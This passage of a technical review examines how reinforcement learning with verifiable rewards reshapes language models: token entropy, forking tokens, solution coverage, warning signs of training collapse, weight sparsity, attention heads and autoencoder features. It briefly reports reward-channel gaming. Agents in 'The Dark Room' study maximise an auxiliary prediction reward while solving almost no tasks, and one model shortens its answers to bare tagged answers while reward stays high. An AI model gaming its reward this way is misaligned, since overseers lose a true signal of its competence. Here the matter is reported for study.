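The left side is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the token reduces uncertainty about whether the answer will be correct. At the overlap in the example, the token can carry at most 0.06 nats. The opening word could carry up to 0.69 nats but carries none. A token therefore needs high entropy to carry much information about correctness, but high entropy doesn't guarantee that it does.

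This limit applies to an average over the tokens that the model samples. At the sign after "33 + 19", choosing the minus raises the chance of success from 20% to 90%, but the base model chooses it only once in 20 attempts. On average, the sign therefore gives about 0.05 nats of information about success.

The forking value that Zhao and colleagues measured has the same property. With two possible tokens, it equals

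$$p(1-p)(a-b)^2$$

where $p$ is the probability of one token, and $a$ and $b$ are the success rates after each. For the sign, the forking value is 0.023. If the model were evenly split between the same two tokens, it would be 0.12. The top fifth of positions by entropy held about two thirds of the total forking value in their measurements, but uncertain positions would hold an outsized share even if the gap in success rates were the same everywhere.

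Entropy is therefore a good guide to where the model's current choices affect the result, but it often misses places where a rare choice would change the result. The current choices matter most for the speed of learning, because reinforcement learning can only reward tokens that the model samples. If the minus sign has a probability of 5%, it appears in a group of eight responses only about a third of the time. This helps explain why training on only the highest-entropy fifth of tokens can work even though some decisive tokens have low entropy.

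*Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* found a matching difference in learning speed. It compared two runs that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on tokens from correct responses, one using only tokens with above-average entropy and the other only those with below-average entropy. The low-entropy run needed 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy on AIME 2024. Low-entropy tokens helped early in training, but the gains soon levelled off.

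High entropy can also result from an earlier mistake, which may help explain why very uncertain tokens were more common in that study's wrong rollouts. A model that has just reached an impossible result may be uncertain about what to write next, even though it made the decisive error several lines earlier.

### Removing tokens one at a time

A more direct way to test whether a token matters is to forbid it and see whether accuracy falls. In *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with a model trained by on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes responses and learns to match a larger model's probabilities at each token. The training signal therefore doesn't come from a program that checks answers. The small model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the larger one had 30 billion parameters.

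The team chose 200 vocabulary items on which the two models still disagreed after training, and banned one item at a time from all of the small model's responses. Only seven of the 200 bans lowered accuracy on MATH500 by at least one point and passed a significance test, and three did so on a test of instruction following. No ban produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy. The items whose bans lowered accuracy included "certain", "strategic" and "Initialize".

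The size of the effect was almost uncorrelated with entropy. On both tests, every correlation was below 0.07 in absolute value, whether the entropy came from the larger model or from the small one before or after training. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a token's importance is unrelated to such signals.

The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. With 200 tests at the 5% level, about ten would be significant by chance, and none of the results survives a correction for multiple testing. All ten significant effects were harmful, which would be unlikely if they were all due to chance, so a few of the bans probably did matter. But if most of the measured effects are noise, they will correlate weakly with any property, even one that does make a token important.

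The bans also apply to a token everywhere it could appear, whereas entropy varies by position. For example, Meng and colleagues found that "the" was among the most frequent tokens at strongly changed positions, although the vast majority of its occurrences were at positions that had barely changed. A model that can't write "certain" may also write "sure" instead, so accuracy can stay the same even if the choice at that point is important.

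The study provides better evidence that a persistent difference between two models is not a reliable sign that a token matters. The tokens on which the models still disagreed after training made up about 18% of the small model's output, yet banning almost any one of them had no measurable effect.

### Choices at the start of a response

In both 32-billion-parameter models that Meng and colleagues studied, average divergence was highest at the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose a little at the end. They link the early peak to the choice of approach and the later rise to formatting the answer and stopping. Individual responses varied widely, and large divergence could occur anywhere in them.

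Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, found that training can also remove alternative solutions at the start. They used Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, using each number once. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, one solution is 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and another is 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A program can list every valid solution, so they could count the ones that a model never finds.

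They call the first number and operator the *entrance* to a solution. Both solutions above start with the entrance "4 ×", while others start with "5 −" or "7 ×". They tracked two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models, one trained with PPO and one with GRPO, and drew 320 responses per problem. Coverage is the average share of a problem's valid solutions that appeared among those responses.

| Run and step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Coverage |
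|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| PPO, step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| PPO, step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| PPO, step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO, step 25 | 12.1% | 75.0% | 46.7% |
| GRPO, step 450 | 42.9% | 62.1% | 26.8% |

Coverage fell by 67% between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run. Even on 58 problems that the model solved at both steps, it fell by about half, from 56.4% to 28.6%. Final coverage was no lower than the base model's, but the base model rarely produced an answer in a valid format, so its low coverage doesn't show that it could produce few solutions. (The text describes the gain in pass@1 since step 50 as more than fiftyfold, but the figures in the table give a factor of 5.6.)

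To locate the loss, Zhou and Li measured the probability that early and late checkpoints assigned to 1,530 valid solutions written by the program. Between steps 25 and 275 of the PPO run, tokens up to the first operator became about 90 times less likely on average (a fall of 4.50 nats in log-probability per token), while later tokens became only about 1.3 times less likely (0.28 nats). The largest drop was at the first number. In the GRPO run, log-probability per token fell by 8.08 nats up to the first operator and by 0.71 nats afterwards.

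They then tested whether the model could still complete solutions that it no longer started. When given only a short opening such as "Let me try: 4 *", the late PPO model completed a solution that began that way 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the opening. Some increase was inevitable, since the model no longer had to choose the opening itself. A more informative comparison is with step 50, when the same openings led to a valid solution only 11.3% of the time. The model had become better at finishing these solutions even as it started them less often.

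The clearest case is a set of 28 entrances that the model used at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. When the researchers supplied these entrances, the step-275 model completed 52.9% of the solutions and the step-50 model completed 47.5%, a difference small enough to be noise.

The entrance decides which solution appears, but often not whether the answer is correct. The timing of an entropy measurement also matters. Among valid solutions in the GRPO run, the entropy over entrances fell from 1.59 to 0.76 nats, so a mask based on the late model's entropy would be less likely to select this choice, even though training had changed it strongly.

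Countdown solutions are short, and a few tokens after the entrance determine the rest of the solution. Zhou and Li used the first calculation in a response as a rough equivalent of the entrance on six ordinary mathematics benchmarks. Its entropy was 30% lower in the SimpleRL version of Qwen2.5-7B than in the base model, and 41% lower in the 14-billion-parameter version, while pass@64 barely changed. When they gave trained models first calculations that only the base model had used, the models still reached a correct answer 85.0% of the time on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500.

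Supervised training preserved much more variety in Countdown. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on several solutions per problem reached 70.9% coverage, with a pass@1 of 33.3%. The late GRPO model had a higher pass@1, 42.9%, but only 26.8% coverage. Even with one example solution per problem, supervised training gave 47.1% coverage. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore change far more token positions, as it did in the 32-billion-parameter comparison, and still leave more ways to reach an answer.

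Reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow the choice of first calculation, either. OLMo-3 7B, an open model that went through supervised training and preference training before RLVR, had a first-calculation entropy of 1.19 nats after supervised training and 1.14 after RLVR. Its accuracy rose from 44.7% to 61.3% between those two points. The OLMo and Qwen models differ in pretraining, data and training stages, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference kept OLMo's first calculations varied.

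## How do the curves move together, and do they warn of sudden changes?

Training logs usually plot entropy, response length and accuracy side by side, and a change in one can look like the cause of a change in another. Some of this joint movement results only from how the metrics are calculated.

### Longer responses change the average

Suppose a model writes responses of 1,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.3 nats. Later in training, it writes the same 1,000 tokens and then another 1,000 that check the result, with an average of 0.1 nats. Policy entropy is now

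$$\frac{1000\times 0.3+1000\times 0.1}{2000}=0.2$$

The logged curve has fallen by a third, although the model is no more certain at any of the original positions. The total entropy of the response has risen from 300 nats to 400. If the extra text had averaged 0.5 nats per token, the curve would have risen to 0.4.

One way to remove this effect is to score the same responses with every checkpoint, as the forking-token study did for its 14-billion-parameter run. The text is then fixed, so a fall in entropy means the model has become more certain about it.

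### An early phase and a later one

In Cui and colleagues' runs, most of the fall in entropy and gain in accuracy came early in training. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains this pattern with two overlapping phases. In the first, the model becomes reliable at routine steps such as arithmetic and formatting. In the second, it improves at planning, and its responses get longer.

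Measuring the phases required separating planning from routine text. The researchers collected phrases of three to five words from correct solutions, grouped them by meaning, and kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. These are typically phrases such as "let's try a different approach" and "we can use the fact that". Tokens inside such a phrase count as planning tokens, and all others count as execution tokens.

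They then tracked eight language and vision-language models during training. The perplexity of execution tokens, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens it writes, dropped sharply at the start and then flattened. Meanwhile, *semantic entropy*, the entropy of the frequencies of the planning phrases, rose steadily in Qwen models and turned upward partway through training in Llama. Response length and accuracy rose with semantic entropy. In stronger starting models, such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the initial phase of falling perplexity was short or absent.

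Execution tokens far outnumber planning tokens, so they largely determine policy entropy, which can fall even as planning language becomes more varied. In one vision-language model, token entropy collapsed while semantic entropy stayed high.

There is weaker evidence that the plans themselves became more varied. Semantic entropy is zero if every solution contains the same single planning phrase, but it rises to log 10, or 2.3 nats, if every solution contains the same ten phrases once each, even though all the solutions may follow the same plan. Longer responses with more kinds of planning phrase can therefore raise semantic entropy without any new methods. When Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by method, they found fewer methods after training under every objective.

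Wang, Xu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to classify the errors in failed responses. Planning errors fell more than other errors in all the models they show. But in Qwen2.5-7B the other errors didn't fall at all, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model first masters routine steps. The researchers suggest that better routine skills don't produce more correct answers while the plan is wrong.

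The training method HICRA raises the advantage of each planning token by 20% of its absolute value. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it scored 31.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 24.9% for GRPO, but results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were mixed. The method also favors planning phrases whether or not they help. For example, if two of eight responses in a group are correct, the advantages are +0.75 for correct responses and −0.25 for incorrect ones, without division by the standard deviation. HICRA changes these to +0.90 and −0.20 for planning tokens, so their sum over the group rises from zero to +0.6. The gains could come partly from more planning language in general.

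The early disappearance of garbled text fits this account, as does Wu and colleagues' observation that reflection words and response length rose together. But the early fall in entropy depends on the training recipe, and it didn't occur in the DAPO run with clip-higher.

### A run that failed within 400 steps

One of the training runs by Yu and colleagues failed abruptly. It used Clip-Cov, which leaves a few entropy-lowering tokens out of each update, on Qwen2.5-7B. At step 3,600 the model solved 60.8% of MATH500, and at step 4,000 it solved 0.2%, or one problem in 500. It stayed near zero from then on. Over the same interval, responses grew until they hit the token limit, and the share with a boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. (The paper's results table gives 72.8% for the step-3,600 checkpoint and doesn't explain the difference.)

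The checker grades only the boxed answer, so it marks a response without one as wrong, however good the reasoning. Only 1% of responses had a boxed answer, so accuracy couldn't exceed 1%. The model had stopped finishing its answers, so we can't tell from the scores whether it could still do the mathematics.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the failure sustained itself, because GRPO learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures. If each response has a 60.8% chance of success, 98% of groups of eight are mixed in this way, compared with fewer than 2% if the chance is 0.2%. Clip-Cov can't restart learning, because it only removes tokens from an update that is already almost empty. In most updates around the failure, there was no difference in reward to learn from and Clip-Cov selected no tokens.

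This loop explains why the model didn't recover, but not why it failed. A group without a learning signal can't make a working model fail. As long as some responses in a group still finished with a correct answer, training should have discouraged those that ran into the limit. Something else must have made the responses start getting longer, and one run isn't enough to identify it. The other 11 training runs in the study didn't fail this way.

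These scores are 400 steps apart, so they also don't show whether accuracy dropped within a few steps or fell steadily by 0.15 points per step. Response length and the boxed-answer rate might have given a warning, but the paper reports only that they changed over the same period as accuracy.

### Entropy that drains away or erupts

Low entropy alone is a poor warning sign. Verma trained several versions of a search agent, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answers questions by calling a retrieval tool over several turns. In the version with no control on entropy, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps. Verma reports that learning stalled, although the reward could still look acceptable. Yet a GRPO run by Jin and colleagues ended with even lower entropy, 0.018 nats, and its accuracy was within a point of their best run's. The tasks differ, but a fixed entropy threshold doesn't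 carry over from one kind of run to another.

Verma's next two versions added an entropy bonus. The larger bonus made entropy explode, and the agent wrote incoherent text. For the smaller bonus, the book's main text reports another collapse, but a table in the appendix lists a slower explosion. The plotted curves can't resolve this conflict or show whether entropy moved before reward, because Verma logged only a few points from each run and interpolated the rest.

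In another of Verma's runs, which trained a 14-billion-parameter coding agent, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 nats in about 30 steps and responses shrank to about four tokens. In the Clip-Cov failure, responses grew to the length limit, so an alarm based on length would have to detect both very short and very long responses.

Entropy can also surge without a bonus. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on household tasks in a text game, online shopping and search. Entropy stayed under control early on and then rose sharply, often after reward had levelled off. In the shopping task, Llama's reward dropped abruptly after the entropy spike. In other runs, reward often stayed level, so a spike doesn't reliably predict a collapse in reward.

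Differences between the inference and training software can also destabilize training. Most systems sample responses with a fast inference program and compute updates with a separate training program. Even with the same weights, the two programs give slightly different probabilities, and the differences add up over a response. If the divergence is 0.001 nats per token, it reaches 1 nat over 1,000 tokens. The gap can be much larger when the inference program uses a compressed copy of the model. In one of Verma's tests, a compressed copy disagreed with the original on 42.8% of tokens.

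*Beyond Precision* (2026) uses response length as a warning of this instability. In its runs with Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, average length could triple within a few steps before training became unstable. It proposes lowering the learning rate with a decay period 1.8 times the number of steps before the surge, so a surge at step 100 would give a decay period of 180 steps. The team chose this factor from its own observations, so it may not suit other models. This evidence about length surges doesn't show that software differences caused the entropy eruptions in the agent runs.

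### Sudden improvement

Accuracy can also jump after a long period near zero. Researchers often call this *grokking*, a term for delayed improvement in supervised learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports such a jump on puzzles that require a short program in an invented language. A program earned a reward only if it passed every test case. The starting 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and training with this reward made no progress.

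They then gave each program partial credit for the share of test cases it passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. They switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, starting from a checkpoint of this warm-up. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, and then the rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

An all-or-nothing score can make steady progress look abrupt. If a program passes each of 20 tests independently with probability 0.8, it passes all of them 1% of the time. At 0.9 the figure is 12%, and at 0.99 it is 82%.

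Learning also speeds up once successes become less rare. Each step in these runs used 48 puzzles, with 16 responses per puzzle. If one response in 10,000 succeeds, a group containing a success appears about once every 13 steps. At one in 100, each step has about seven such groups, so the model gets more than 90 times as many chances to learn from a success. The jump may therefore reflect a real change in the speed of learning as well as the choice of score. Plotting the success rate on a logarithmic scale would show any rise from 0.01% to 1%, which is almost invisible on an ordinary axis.

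*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) derives the same pattern mathematically for a mixture of easier and harder problems. When each difficulty level is much harder than the one before, reward on the next level stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly. During that time, updates from the easier problems continue to improve features needed for the harder ones, even after reward on the easier problems has levelled off, so both reward curves can be flat while the model is still making progress.

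Other jumps have simpler causes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy and response length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the length cap. Small test sets can also produce apparent jumps. Verma's best search agent scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions, but 55.6% and 44.0% in two later evaluations with 500 questions. With 36 questions, the 95% margin of error is about 16 points, so a ten-point rise between checkpoints could be noise.

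### Which curves gave notice?

Verma reports that the number of turns the search agent took per question spiked about 15 steps before reward fell, and he suggests an alarm at 1.5 times the usual number. Both the pattern and the threshold come from four failed experiments with a different way of combining rewards. Two of these are logged as showing no learning, so few of the four had much reward that could fall. Verma gives no count of false alarms.

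*RAGEN* (2025), a study of agents that act over several turns, tracked the standard deviation of rewards. In a small grid game called FrozenLake, it dropped sharply at step 40, and average reward collapsed at step 90. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, both fell together near step 10. The FrozenLake agent was performing almost perfectly when the standard deviation fell, which weakens the evidence that the drop warned of the collapse. If a reward is either 0 or 1 and the success rate is $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.5 at 50% success and 0.22 at 95%, so a healthy run approaching perfect performance would show the same drop.

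*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) provides a better test, training agents with a small extra reward for predicting their next observation. When every attempt in a group fails, only the extra reward differs between attempts, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies that difference, just as it magnifies a length penalty when every response is correct. In the household game, the agents learned to predict almost perfectly but solved almost none of their tasks. Removing the division restored performance to the level of ordinary training.

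Wang's warning rule uses entropy, length and the accuracy of the model's predictions about its next observation. In a held-out test, it detected all three collapses 13 to 73 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs. This is the strongest evidence that training curves can give useful warning, but three detections out of three are still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%. The rule also needs prediction accuracy, which isn't available in ordinary mathematics training because the model doesn't predict its next observation.

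*Long-MDR* (2026) takes a more cautious approach with research agents that use tools for more than 75 turns. It treats a fall in entropy as a collapse only if it persists and reward has stopped rising. After a collapse, training restarts from the last checkpoint before it, with a stronger entropy bonus and a lower learning rate. The reward condition is sensible because an alarm based on entropy alone would go off in almost every ordinary run. But a healthy run that has finished learning can also meet both conditions. And because the alarm waits for reward to level off, it can help rescue a run only after it has stalled.

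Smoothing can create a false warning. Yu and colleagues plot some of their entropy curves as centered moving averages over 50 records, so each point includes about 25 later records. If entropy dropped suddenly at record 1,000, the smoothed curve would begin to fall around record 975. Someone comparing it with an unsmoothed accuracy curve would see entropy change about 25 records earlier, even if both had changed at the same moment. Averaging only past records avoids this error but makes real changes appear late.

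## What has been found inside the trained networks?

The evidence so far comes from the text models write and the probability they give each token. Other researchers have looked inside the networks at the stored weights, the attention heads that carry information between positions, and the activations, which are the numbers a network computes for each token. The studies of weights cover models of many sizes, but most of those on heads and activations use models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

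### How many weights change

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Depending on the model, training left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged (86.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero), while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that changed were spread over nearly all layers. The changes to a typical weight matrix were nearly full rank, spanning more than 99% of the independent directions available.

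The team trained a model with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, and noted which weights had changed by the end. They then repeated the run with the other weights frozen to test whether those weights matter. The second model scored 72.2% on MATH500, compared with 69.8% for the first, and 90.5% of its weights matched the first model's. Training can therefore succeed without changing the frozen weights, although the team needed a complete run to identify them.

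Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text that the model was already likely to write, which requires little change. Later studies point to the number format. Most training software runs the model in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. A weight has to move by roughly 1/256 of its size before its bfloat16 value changes, which is about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. One update moves a weight by about the learning rate, typically 0.000003, so it would take about 26 updates in the same direction to change the bfloat16 value.

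In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) measured gradients and weight changes in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bfloat16 value after the update. The training program also keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small updates add up until some are large enough to change the bfloat16 value, so far more weights change over a whole run than in a single step.

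In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation by raising the learning rate, and the sparsity largely disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that the sparsity mostly disappeared when weights were stored in 32 bits. So weights counted as "unchanged" have often changed, but by too little for the storage format to record.

The original count had a second problem. Mukherjee and colleagues treated any difference up to 0.00001 as zero, so a weight that went from 0.0001 to 0.000109 counted as unchanged despite growing by 9%. Zhu and colleagues used a test that takes a weight's size into account and found 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised training. The difference between the two kinds of training remains, but the share of unchanged weights varies between reinforcement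 learning runs. It was lowest in two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had trained for a long time on mixed tasks. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) likewise found that the share fell as a PPO run went on.

Rounding less easily explains where the visible changes occur. Zhu and colleagues compared five versions of the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on different data with several algorithms. In one middle layer, the sets of changed weights had an overlap of 0.55 to 0.60 (shared weights divided by all weights changed in either version), compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The overlap disappeared when they rotated the starting weights without changing the network's output. They conclude that the pretrained weights steer the updates, mostly away from the directions in which the weight matrices are strongest. Rounding may still contribute to the overlap, because small weights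 need only small changes to become visible and all five versions started with the same small weights.

These results may be unrelated to the finding that most token positions hardly change. A transformer uses nearly all of its weights at every position, so the number of weights that change does not determine how many predictions change.

### Directions in weight space

Researchers can also treat all the weights as one point, which training moves through a space with billions of dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of weight changes that can be applied more or less strongly. Mistral's 2025 report on its Magistral reasoning models describes a direction along which response length and reward both grow. This connects the weights to the length curve more directly than counting changed weights does. It doesn't show that longer responses caused the higher reward, because a single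 direction can combine several changes that happened together during training.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared the weights of two code-writing models trained by reinforcement learning, whose programs balance correctness and efficiency differently. The weights differed by similar amounts in almost every layer. The ten strongest directions in each layer accounted for only 10% to 19% of the difference, so it can't be summarized by a few directions.

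The study then built hybrid networks from the layers of both models. Exchanging the first or last quarter of the 64 layers had almost no effect on behavior. The middle half accounted for the whole shift in behavior, and layers 24 to 31 accounted for about half of it. This intervention shows that how much a layer changed is a poor guide to its importance. The study tested efficiency on a coding task, so different layers may control reasoning length.

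### Attention heads that come and go

An attention head selects earlier positions in the text and copies information from them to the current one. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for heads that became important during training. They compared a model's internal computation when it opened an answer like a reasoning model ("Okay, so I have this problem") with its computation when it opened like a base model ("To determine"). The connections that contributed most to the difference formed a *circuit*. They counted a head as new if it was in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

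Park and colleagues repeated this every 100 steps while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. Under supervised fine-tuning, new heads mostly stayed once they appeared, and about half of them had appeared by step 100. Under GRPO, far fewer heads appeared, and their number rose and fell with the reward. They interpret this as a search in which training adds heads and drops the ones that don't help.

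The evidence for a search is only a correlation between two fluctuating curves. The circuit also contains a fixed number of the strongest connections, so a head near the cutoff can enter or leave even if its contribution barely changes. The comparison looks at how a response opens, and the reasoning that follows may involve different heads.

They also took the heads found after 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K and changed their strength in the base model. Strengthening these heads by 30% raised accuracy on MATH from 56% to 60% but lowered it on AIME 2024 and AMC, another contest. Halving their strength raised MATH accuracy to 63% but cut AIME accuracy from 13.3% to 3.3%, or from four problems solved to one. Since MATH accuracy improved in both cases, the test doesn't show that these heads help or hurt reasoning in general.

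Results were also mixed for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to imitate its responses. Switching off the new heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its AIME 2025 accuracy from 26.6% to 16.6%. Doing the same in the 7-billion-parameter model raised its AIME 2024 accuracy from 40.0% to 53.3%. Each contest has 30 problems, so these are differences of three and four problems.

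Park and colleagues link stronger heads to overthinking on easy problems, but they measure how their interventions affect accuracy, not length. *ThinkEdit* (2025) edits selected attention heads in models distilled from R1 so that the models no longer cut their reasoning too short. Attention heads can therefore control how long a model reasons. Because those models learned long reasoning by imitation, the experiment does not show whether reinforcement learning lengthens responses by changing the same heads.

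### Sorting updates by attention entropy

Attention can also be used to sort the tokens in a response. In May 2026, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, did this with *attention entropy*, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the earlier text when it produces a token. If $a_{t,j}$ is the share of attention that position $t$ gives to position $j$, averaged over the heads of one layer, and $N_t$ is the number of visible positions, then

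$$H_t^{\text{att}}=\frac{-\sum_{j} a_{t,j}\log a_{t,j}}{\log N_t}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. With 1,000 visible positions, attention spread evenly over 4 of them gives 0.20, and over 250 gives 0.80. Averaging the heads first can hide sharp attention. If 32 heads each attended to a single, different position, the result would be 0.50, although each head alone would give 0.

Attention entropy measures how widely a model spreads its attention over the preceding text, while token entropy measures how uncertain it is about the next token. A model may attend to the whole problem and still be certain of the next token. Across nearly 98,000 tokens, the correlation between the two measures was only −0.19.

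Li and colleagues call the 20% of tokens with the lowest attention entropy in each response *anchors* and the 20% with the highest *explorers*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with DAPO on different subsets of tokens, as Wang and colleagues had done with forking tokens. Accuracies are percentages, and the average covers AIME and three other mathematics benchmarks.

| Tokens in the update | AIME | Average |
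|---|---|---|
| All | 5.83 | 34.39 |
| Random 20% | 8.12 | 33.70 |
| High token entropy only | 1.84 | 34.35 |
| Anchors only | 5.60 | 31.72 |
| Explorers only, all runs | 4.62 | 22.10 |
| Explorers only, runs that did not collapse | 12.31 | 35.80 |

Training on anchors was stable but performed slightly worse than ordinary training. Training on explorers collapsed in five of eight runs, with very short responses, unstable length or degenerate reasoning. The other three runs had the best AIME scores in the table, and Li and colleagues take this as a sign that explorers provide a useful but volatile signal. The comparison is selective because it leaves out the five collapsed runs, which the averages imply scored close to zero on AIME.

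In these runs, training only on high-entropy "forking" tokens matched ordinary training on average but did worse on AIME, where Wang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues had mostly found gains at this model size. Training on a random fifth of the tokens gave better AIME results than training on the high-entropy ones. The checker accepted only boxed answers, and AIME scores were very low throughout, so formatting could explain part of these differences.

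The team then kept all the tokens and varied their weights. A schedule that favored low attention entropy early and high attention entropy later raised the average to 37.15%. The reverse schedule raised it to 36.85%, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The order seemed to matter on AIME, where the two schedules scored 9.75% and 3.78%, respectively. Measuring attention entropy in an earlier layer gave the best average, 37.40%.

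All of these interventions act on the training updates, not on attention itself. So they show that tokens with different attention entropy affect training differently, but not that attending broadly makes a token's update volatile. Anchors and explorers also remained distinct throughout training, so the collapse of token entropy has no obvious counterpart in attention.

### Tracking features across 13 checkpoints

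Activations are hard to interpret directly, because each number in an activation vector usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few directions, called *features*, from a long list. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the text on which it is most active. One feature might respond to paragraph breaks and another to units of measurement.

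Features are hard to compare across checkpoints if each checkpoint has its own autoencoder, because feature 500 in one doesn't correspond to feature 500 in the next. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, solved this by training one autoencoder on activations from all the checkpoints. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps and saved it every 50, which gave 13 checkpoints including the starting model. Their autoencoder had 12,288 features, 32 of which could be active at a time. They then measured each feature's *drift*, its average activation at the end of training minus its average in the starting model.

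Only about ten features changed substantially. The ones that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the marks that begin and end formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new step. The ones that grew weaker responded to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting text. The largest drift rose from 0.013 in layer 6 to 0.060 in layer 27, next to the output. But later layers build on the output of earlier ones, so a change that starts in the middle of the network can also show up at the end.

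By the final checkpoint, the overlap between the active features and the original ones had fallen from 1 to 0.72. About 86% of the total strengthening took place before step 50, in the first twelfth of the run. Du and colleagues' description of the drift as small and gradual therefore needs qualifying. Most of the fall in entropy in Cui and colleagues' runs came equally early. The similar timing suggests a link, but the models and settings differ, and Du and colleagues published no entropy curve to compare with their features.

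The measurement is also limited to the model's state at the last token of the question, before the response begins, so it can't show what changes at a forking token in the middle of the reasoning. In addition, the autoencoder fails to reproduce about 52% of the variance in the activations. Training could have changed that part without affecting any of the measured features.

### What steering the features restores

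The team then tested whether these features cause the improvement. They added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting model's activations in layer 27 as it wrote its answers, a method called *steering*. The reward had required a correct answer inside tags or a box, so they scored correctness and format separately, in percent.

| | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | In the required format |
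|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| Before training, with steering | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |
| After 600 steps of GRPO | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

Steering reproduced the effect of training, and adding random directions did not. But most of that effect was formatting. The share of answers that were correct in any format rose by only 3.3 points with training and 5.8 with steering, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. In one example, the starting model worked out the right answer, 7, but left off the tags and got no credit. (The paper's abstract says that steering recovers around 80% of the gain, while these figures put it at slightly more than all of it.)

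The 600-step run had levelled off because its learning rate was scheduled to decline. After 2,000 more steps at a constant rate, accuracy counting answers in any format reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model in the same evaluation. Use of the required format rose from 10.8% to 98.3%. So longer training did improve the model's mathematics, after the change in format.

Du and colleagues looked for features that support the calculation itself by selecting those that met four criteria, such as being active in rare correct solutions and on difficult questions. Removing these features from the trained model cut accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH500. Removing a set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than one point. Removing the selected features had almost no effect on MMLU, a test of general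 knowledge, or on logic problems, so they seem to matter for arithmetic in particular.

Adding the arithmetic features to the starting model did much less. Holding them at a chosen level recovered about 6 points of a 34-point gain. The trained model kept these features active throughout its response, while in the starting model they faded as the response went on. Du and colleagues conclude that the features belong to a computation that the model has to sustain as it writes, and that holding them at a fixed level can't replace it. This difference in activity over time is the closest their study comes to an internal explanation of longer reasoning, but they did not test whether keeping the features active makes responses longer.

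In one of their runs, average response length on the training questions fell from 205 tokens to 9 while reward stayed high, because the model had learned to give only the answer, in tags. On GSM8K and MATH500 it still wrote solutions of normal length, and the arithmetic features remained active. The change was limited to the kind of question used in training, even though the logged length curve looked like a general collapse of reasoning.

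The same kinds of formatting features grew stronger in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but tests of their effects in those models were inconclusive. Feature drift also varied between training algorithms, with an average rank correlation of 0.42. The features that weakened were more consistent across algorithms than those that grew stronger.

### Tic-tac-toe and a frozen dictionary

Learning the answer format can't explain every gain from reinforcement learning. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) used GRPO to train three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play tic-tac-toe, saving a checkpoint every 300 steps. The trained models chose the best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and setup. Untrained models that were forced to use the required answer format did so in 0.4% to 8% of positions.

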